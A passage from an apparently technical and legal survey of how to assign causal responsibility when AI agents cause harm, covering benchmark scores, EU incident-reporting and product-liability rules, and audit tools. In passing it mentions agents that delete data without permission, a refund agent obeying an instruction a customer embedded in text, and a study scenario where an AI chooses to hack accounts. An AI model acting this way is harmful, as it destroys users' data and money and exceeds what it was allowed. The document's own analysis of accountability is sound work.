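The law treats some joint omissions differently from Audita. Suppose two supervisors must both confirm a halt and neither does. Either omission is enough to let the accident happen, so Audita gives each supervisor ½. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law mostly holds neither supervisor liable in such cases, although it does impose liability when two harmful acts were each sufficient to cause the harm.

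### Scores on CulpaBench

Du and Chen's second test, CulpaBench, is a set of simulated accidents in a robot facility. The physics is deterministic, so they can rerun each accident exactly. The table shows the mean error for each type of accident across 300 cases. The judge in the table is the one that reads the whole record at once.

| Method | Either command enough | Second command had no effect | Preemption | Omission | Chain of delegation | Average |
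|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audita with duties | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Audita without duties | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.367 |
| Language-model judge | 0.500 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.303 |
| Single-step replay | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.095 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.452 |

Shapley values came closest to Audita in the live experiment but do worst here, while the judge beats the version of Audita without duties. The second-best method therefore depends heavily on the mix of failures.

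Du and Chen computed the correct labels with separate code, but from the same definition that Audita uses. A participant's label is its Halpern-Pearl grade if it breached a duty and zero if it did not. Audita's perfect score of 0.000 therefore shows that it calculates this quantity correctly, but not that this is the right quantity to calculate.

The incident with two planners shows how much this matters. Du and Chen describe the error as the total difference between the reported and correct grades. Their scores for this type of incident match that description exactly if we rescale each set of grades to add up to 1, halve the total difference, and assume that only the planners breached a duty. The last column shows what the scores would have been if the labels had ignored duties.

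| Method | Each planner | Dispatcher and robot, each | Error, duty-aware labels | Error, purely causal labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audita with duties | 1/2 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| Audita without duties | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| Single-step replay | 0 | 1/2 | 1.000 | 0.333 |
| Shapley values | 1/12 | 5/12 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| Judge that names one planner | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.833 |

With purely causal labels, Shapley values come second and the full version of Audita does worse than single-step replay. Much of the published error therefore reflects whether a method was given the duties. Single-step replay is an exception because it also misses both planners entirely.

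A fairer test would give every method the list of breaches and let it discard participants who had followed the rules. Shapley values would then give each planner ½, with no error, and would also be exact when the second command had no effect. Du and Chen's tables don't include this combination.

The live scores probably have the same problem. If the labels gave the solver and the aggregator equal grades in 138 of 145 incidents, a judge that names only one culprit would have an average error of about 0.48 even if it always named a real cause. The judge's actual error was 0.589. Being limited to one name is a weakness, but a different one from misreading the record.

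### Preemption without a backup

Single-step replay found no cause in the preemption pattern examined earlier, but it makes no errors on CulpaBench's preemption cases because they have a different structure. In CulpaBench, a supervisor halts a dangerous command before it takes effect, and a later command causes the accident. The halted command would not cause the accident if the later one were removed, so the later command is an ordinary but-for cause: without it, there would be no accident.

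The variant of the PocketOS deletion with a clean-up job would be a harder test, because the job would have deleted the volume if the agent had not. Audita's check on effects would remove the idle job before grading, and the agent's request would get a grade of 1. But that grade would be hard to confirm by replay. If the rerun included the job, the volume would disappear anyway and Audita would have to withdraw a correct finding. If the rerun left the job out, Audita would falsely certify that the volume would have survived without the request.

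It is also uncertain how often the other patterns occur. Du and Chen based CulpaBench on 42 public records of robot accidents. Eleven involved a missing safeguard and seven an unexpected start during maintenance, but none involved two faults that were each sufficient to cause the accident. They kept this type in the benchmark because lawyers and philosophers regard it as a hard case. Single-step replay and Shapley values score worst on it.

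### Accidents with no one to blame

Du and Chen also simulated 300 accidents caused by outside events. Audita named no participant as responsible, while the language-model judges named one every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another test, they simulated 74 accidents during maintenance in which the only breach was a supervisor's failure to send a halt. Audita identified this breach each time. Single-step replay always named the one participant that had acted. When the supervisor was not on their list of candidates, the judges named an innocent participant in 67% to 100% of runs.

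Whether judges accuse someone depends on the setting. In *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026), six language-model agents ran a simulated supply chain and filed reports, which another model audited. When nothing was wrong and no agent raised an alarm, the auditor made no accusations across 7,996 cases. After a false alarm, it named an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with one model running the chain and 62.6% with another. Du and Chen's judges knew that an accident had happened, which may be why they always looked for a culprit.

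Arslan then deleted the report field in which agents stated where they thought the fault began. When no agent had named the true origin, this raised the auditor's accuracy from about 4% to 45% with one of the chain models. When an agent had named it, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 55.7%. These results give some support to Audita's rule that one participant's allegations can't be evidence of another's breach, at least where agents often guess wrong.

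### Changing only the duty

Du and Chen also changed the standard of conduct while keeping the causal facts of their incidents fixed. Every causal grade stayed the same, but findings of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. They can flip because culpability requires both a breach of duty and a causal grade above zero. In the maths example, an aggregator breaches a duty to report the majority answer when it reports 15. If its duty were instead to report the answer with the most detailed working, and that answer was 15, it would have complied. Du and Chen therefore say that a verdict must be reported with the standard it applies.

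People's causal judgements also depend on rules. In an experiment that Halpern and Hitchcock describe, a professor and an administrative assistant each took a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving her with none when she needed to take a message. Only assistants were allowed to take pens. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the claim that the professor caused the problem at 2.2 and the same claim about the assistant at −1.2, although the receptionist needed only one of the two pens. But the rule has to be specific enough to apply before anyone knows the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that "don't cause problems" wouldn't work, because deciding whether someone broke it requires first deciding who caused the problem.

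Keeping breach separate from causation also protects compliant components. Insiders can arrange events so that a compliant component becomes causally necessary for the harm, but Audita will then report it as involved but not culpable.

Audita judges breaches only from a participant's own messages and the inputs it received. A solver's duty, for instance, is to give the answer that its own working leads to, so a solver that reasons consistently to a wrong answer has breached nothing. Du and Chen prove that when such errors can cause harm, no standard based only on the record can clear everyone who followed the rules and also catch every harmful wrong answer. A component that has breached no duty may therefore still need repair, and may even be the part most worth replacing.

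A finding of culpability can also be too broad. Du and Chen introduce causation as the question of whether the violation made a difference, but their formal definition requires only some breach and some positive grade. Suppose the dispatcher in the two-planner incident had breached a duty to log its command. Their definition would make it culpable, even though logging the command would have changed nothing. According to Wright and Puppe (2016) in *Causation*, a fundamental requirement of legal responsibility is that the wrongful aspect of the conduct caused the injury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that courts deny liability on this ground only occasionally and inconsistently.

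An auditor can apply the stricter requirement by replacing the command with one that complies with the duty, instead of deleting it, and checking whether the harm still occurs. Du and Chen already do something similar for omissions by inserting the halt that the supervisor would have sent under its registered policy.

### What Audita needs to run

The search for causes takes about twice as long with each additional candidate. In the simulated facility it took 0.92 seconds with eight candidates, 15 seconds with twelve and 62 seconds with fourteen. Du and Chen put the practical limit near eight because they allow one second per query. An auditor can wait longer, but if the time keeps doubling, 20 candidates would take a little over an hour and 30 would take about 47 days.

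Replay is a more serious limit. On hosted models, which don't repeat exactly, Audita has to compare failure rates. The rate has to fall by the chosen margin plus an allowance for chance of

2 √( ln(4/α) / 2n )

where n is the number of reruns with the suspected cause and the number without it, and α is the accepted risk of a false confirmation. With α at 5%, the allowance is 66 percentage points for 20 reruns of each kind and 21 points for 200. Confirming the refund agent's drop from 25% to 5% would take about 220 reruns of each kind, even with a margin of zero. The formula is very cautious, and an ordinary significance test would need far fewer.

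Audita also depends on a complete record. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between participants to unrecorded channels, Audita did not wrongly blame anyone in any of the 1,200 cases, but it missed 0.157 of the responsibility on average. In a real agent, a database that two components edit could easily be such a channel.

Who&When contains only recordings, which can't be rerun, so for this dataset Du and Chen tested a reduced version of Audita that reads the record and considers each agent's role. It named the right agent in 40.8% of runs, below all three judges, which scored between 41.3% and 51.1%.

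## European incident reports and liability claims

Audita separates duty, breach and causation because courts do, but legal processes often require less causal detail than it provides. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must report a serious incident once a causal link is reasonably likely. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a court can sometimes presume that a defect caused the damage. Neither law prescribes a formal test of causation, though some questions they raise resemble the but-for test and others resemble a division into shares.

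### When a company has to report

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to a national regulator. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
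- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes this test broad. If an AI system misreads a scan and a patient is injured because a doctor relied on the result, the provider still has to report, even though the doctor's decision came between the system and the injury. Malfunctions can include misclassifications, downtime and unexpected behaviour, according to Hunton's summary of draft guidance from the European Commission.

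The provider has to report the incident as soon as it establishes a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete, so the provider doesn't have to finish hundreds of reruns before the deadline.

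The provider must then investigate. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Rewriting a faulty prompt as part of the investigation could break this rule, but replaying the run on a copy should not.

High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and safety functions in regulated products. Article 73 would not normally cover a coding agent like the one at PocketOS, or a shop's refund agent, even if the cause of its failure were clear.

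### What applies in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but not Article 73, which took effect on the Act's general start date.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
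| Report serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Log events automatically, in high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Log events automatically, in AI that is part of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The second row has less effect than it seems to. The Omnibus postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly or public authorities are meant to use them. On a literal reading, a company that sells a recruitment agent in December 2026 and never redesigns it may never have to report an incident under Article 73.

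The EU AI Act's logging duty, once it begins, will only partly help investigators. *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires logs to record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. A log can meet this requirement without containing the full context or saved state that a replay needs, and nothing in the article resembles a replay certificate. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months.

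The Omnibus may help more with replay. If one company supplies both the model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises that system. The AI Office can order the company to give it access to the system and to retain any data the Office considers necessary.

### Root causes and general-purpose models

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

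The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, goes into more detail about causes. Signatories must report the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. The analysis covers the model outputs that directly or indirectly led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. First reports are due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and final reports within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

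This format would suit the refund agent, because the customer's embedded instruction was an input to the model. It would suit PocketOS less well, because Railway's immediate deletion came after the model's output and did not contribute to it. The deletion would therefore appear in the chain of events but not necessarily in the root-cause analysis. The code also doesn't require signatories to test a root cause by rerunning anything.

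### Agents as products

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even if they were not at fault. It covers products that companies place on the market or first use commercially after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original wording, "after 9 December", which left products first sold on that day under neither the old directive nor the new one.

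Software is a product under the directive, including software that customers use over the internet. A component can be intangible, and can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A hosted model and a storage tool can therefore both be components of an agent.

Information by itself is not a product, so an outdated policy page would probably not count as one. But the European Union counts a service that supplies live traffic data to a navigation system as a component, and a lookup service that continually supplies policy pages to an agent is similar.

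Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that an agent's harm can arise from a combination of parts that no one manufactures. That is too pessimistic when one company assembles the agent or sells it under its own name, because the directive treats that company as the manufacturer of the whole. The argument is stronger when users connect tools themselves, because a manufacturer doesn't become responsible for a tool merely by making the connection possible.

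Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of data not used for work. PocketOS could not use it to recover its losses, and Yue could claim for her emails only if she didn't use them professionally. A customer who lost only money from a wrong refund limit couldn't claim, because pure economic loss does not qualify.

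### One claim against three companies

In an invented example, a woman asks an app to remove duplicates from her private photo archive. The app's model generates a command to delete a folder that contains her only copies. The app sends the command to the storage tool without asking her, and the tool deletes the folder at once, with no undo period. A specialist recovers the photos for €6,000.

The companies involved are the model supplier, the tool supplier and the deployer, which built the app and sells it under its own name. The claimant would have lost nothing if the model had chosen correctly, the app had asked for confirmation, or the tool had allowed an undo, so each of these three failures is a but-for cause of her loss.

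To win against the deployer, the claimant has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The causal question is roughly whether she would have suffered the loss if the app had been that safe. This is close to a but-for test and is more specific than the Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets an investigator consider any alternative value.

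She doesn't have to show which component failed, because the deployer is also liable for defective components that it chose to integrate. To hold a supplier liable as well, she has to show that its component was defective and made the app defective, not just that it was a but-for cause. The model supplier could argue that occasional mistakes are normal for a model and that a safe app would have asked for confirmation. If it proves that the defect is attributable to the app's design, it is not liable.

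Now suppose that the model's command and a separate fault in the storage tool destroyed the photos at the same moment, and that either alone would have been enough. Neither is then a but-for cause by itself, which is the usual problem with overdetermination. The woman's claim against the deployer still passes the but-for test because the app is treated as one product, and an app without defects would have had neither fault.

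Her claims against the suppliers are harder. Each supplier could replay the incident without its own fault and truthfully report that she would have lost the photos anyway. Under the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition, the two faults are parts of one cause, so neither replay shows that a supplier's fault was irrelevant. The directive has no rule for this case, so national courts would have to decide whether such a replay is a defence.

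### When a court can presume the cause

The woman can't inspect the model or the deployer's logs. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The defendant may also have to create documents by compiling existing evidence. A replay produces new evidence, so a court probably could not order one under this rule. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, which matters if she sues only the deployer and the model supplier holds the records.

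A court will presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

The second situation can include a product that lacks a legally required logging function. Once the AI Act's logging duty applies, a missing log could help the claimant. But a log that did exist may be gone before the claimant sues, because the claimant has three years to sue and the company may delete its logs after six months.

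The court must also presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such defects typically cause. According to the European Union, courts should judge this mainly from similar cases. A pattern across many failures can thus support a finding about one failure, although it does not show what happened on that occasion. The defendant can rebut the presumption, and could try to do so with a well-documented replay.

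A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If the defect or its effect would be excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. She doesn't have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

Suppose the app as sold destroys the photos in 40 of 100 replays, and a corrected version does so in 10 of 100. Ignoring sampling error, the bound used for the refund agent gives a probability of at least 75% that the defect was a but-for cause. That would probably count as "likely" under the directive. If the two rates were closer, the probability could be above or below 50%, and the directive doesn't set a percentage for "likely".

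### Who repays whom

If all three companies are liable, the woman can demand the full €6,000 from any one of them. Lawyers call this joint and several liability. She doesn't need a Shapley value or a degree of responsibility, because the amount she can claim from a company doesn't depend on how much that company contributed to the harm.

The company that pays can then seek repayment from the others. Under a Shapley division, each company would bear €2,000, because three necessary conditions have equal Shapley values. But the directive leaves the method of division to national law, and the result depends on how the parties count the conditions, as with Railway's share of the PocketOS loss. Listing the deployer's missing confirmation and its overly broad deletion permission separately would raise its share to €3,000.

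Contracts can also override the shares. A manufacturer that integrates a small software company's component may agree not to seek repayment from that company. If the deployer has such an agreement with the tool supplier, it cannot recover the supplier's share, even where national law would otherwise divide the loss equally.

| Who pays the woman first | Deployer bears | Model supplier bears | Tool supplier bears |
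|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | €4,000 | €2,000 | €0 |
| Model supplier | €2,000 | €2,000 | €2,000 |

The model supplier is not a party to the agreement, so it can presumably still seek repayment from the tool supplier. The causes are the same in both rows, but the deployer's loss doubles if the woman sues it first.

The directive also does not divide liability by causal share when an outsider contributes to the damage. If an attacker had hidden the deletion command in a photo caption, the attacker would be another but-for cause, but the companies would remain just as liable to the woman. Their liability could be reduced if her own negligence had contributed to the loss, for example if she had not installed an update that would have prevented it.

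| Question | Closest formal method | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Did the defect cause the damage? | but-for or Halpern-Pearl test | the court may presume the answer |
| Did the component make the product defective? | but-for test, with the defect as the outcome | the component must itself be defective |
| How much can the injured person claim from each company? | none | the full amount from any liable company |
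| Who repays whom? | Shapley values | national law and contracts decide |

### Which part people call the cause

Judges and lawyers also have intuitions about causes. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how laypeople judge an AI system with two parts. In the study, 160 people in the UK and US read a story about an AI that hacked bank accounts. Its language model planned the theft and directed an "agentic tool", which retrieved the credentials and made the transfers.

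Half the participants read that the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack. The other half read that the user had ordered the hacking. Both groups rated the user, the model and the tool separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rating | User | Language model | Agentic tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chose to hack: causality | 25.0 | 68.7 | 78.4 |
| AI chose to hack: blame | 28.2 | 69.9 | 79.3 |
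| AI chose to hack: likelihood of the loss without this party | 31.4 | 24.1 | 20.7 |
| User ordered the hacking: causality | 88.7 | 51.8 | 56.7 |

When the AI chose to hack, participants rated the tool as significantly more causal and more blameworthy than the model. But their estimates of how likely the loss would have been without the tool and without the model did not differ significantly. Their causal ratings therefore don't follow the but-for test. They don't follow Shapley values either, which would treat two equally necessary parts alike. When the user ordered the hacking, causal ratings for the tool and the model did not differ significantly.

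Carro and Lagnado suggest that people blamed the tool more because it was closer to the harm. The story's description of the tool as autonomous may also have contributed. People put more blame on the part that carried out the theft, and an investigator might similarly blame the refund call instead of the decision that led to it.

The number of parts mattered too. In an earlier study with a similar story but an undivided AI, the user's causality rating was 50.9, about twice the rating here. Splitting one necessary component into two would also lower a user's Shapley value, but only from 1/2 to 1/3. The participants' ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, so splitting the AI didn't require them to lower the user's rating.

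Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. If so, the photo app's tool supplier has some reason to worry, because its tool carried out the deletion. But British and American volunteers' judgments about a single fictional crime are weak evidence of how a European court would divide liability for an accidental loss.

### What audit tools put in their reports

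Companies that need a causal finding may use an automated audit tool. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads the record of a finished run and checks ten aspects of it, including planning, memory, tool selection and tool results. It then reports a primary cause, any secondary causes, the affected components, an explanation and a confidence level.

*AgentAudit* compares each stage of a run with a correct or expected result, without changing the run or executing it again. It uses a language model as a judge where the comparison requires interpretation. The confidence attached to each check reflects how well the rules, text similarity measures and judges agree, not the probability that repairing the component would have prevented the failure.

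These comparisons are still useful. If a tool returns a fare of $5,000 and the model reports $1,000, *AgentAudit* attributes the error to the model, not the tool. In the refund example with two outdated sources, it could flag the page and the note, both of which a but-for test would miss. But it would presumably flag them even if the model had learned the old limit in training and used neither. It also needs the correct answer at each stage, which is easier to supply in a simulation than after a real incident.

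The other tools differ in how much they test:

| Tool or proposal | Causal output | Does it rest on executed changes? |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentAudit* | primary and secondary causes, with confidence | no |
| Causal Agent Replay | changes in failure rates, with intervals | yes |
| Audita | graded causes and breaches of duty | yes, where the incident can be rerun |
| Hu and colleagues | each party's contribution to the risk | not necessarily |

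A label from *AgentAudit* might be enough to show that a causal link is reasonably likely, which triggers a report under the AI Act. It might also help make a claim plausible enough for a court to order disclosure. A defendant rebutting a presumption of causation would need stronger evidence, such as reruns with the suspected defect removed.

Hu and colleagues define a party's causal contribution as the probability of harm in the actual run minus the probability with that party's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. They call this quantity a "theoretical anchor" that is not directly observed, and suggest approximating it from logs, permission records, replay and ablation. A party that could reasonably have foreseen the harm bears responsibility in proportion to its contribution. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards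 or monitoring.

In the original photo case, each company's contribution is 1 − 0 = 1, so the companies share responsibility equally if each could have foreseen the loss. When the model's command and the storage fault are each enough to destroy the photos, removing either leaves the loss certain, so each supplier's contribution is 1 − 1 = 0. The deployer's contribution is also 0 if its only relevant decision was to omit the confirmation, because the storage fault would still have destroyed the photos. All responsibility then passes to the institutions, but under the directive the woman could still recover the full €6,000 from the deployer.
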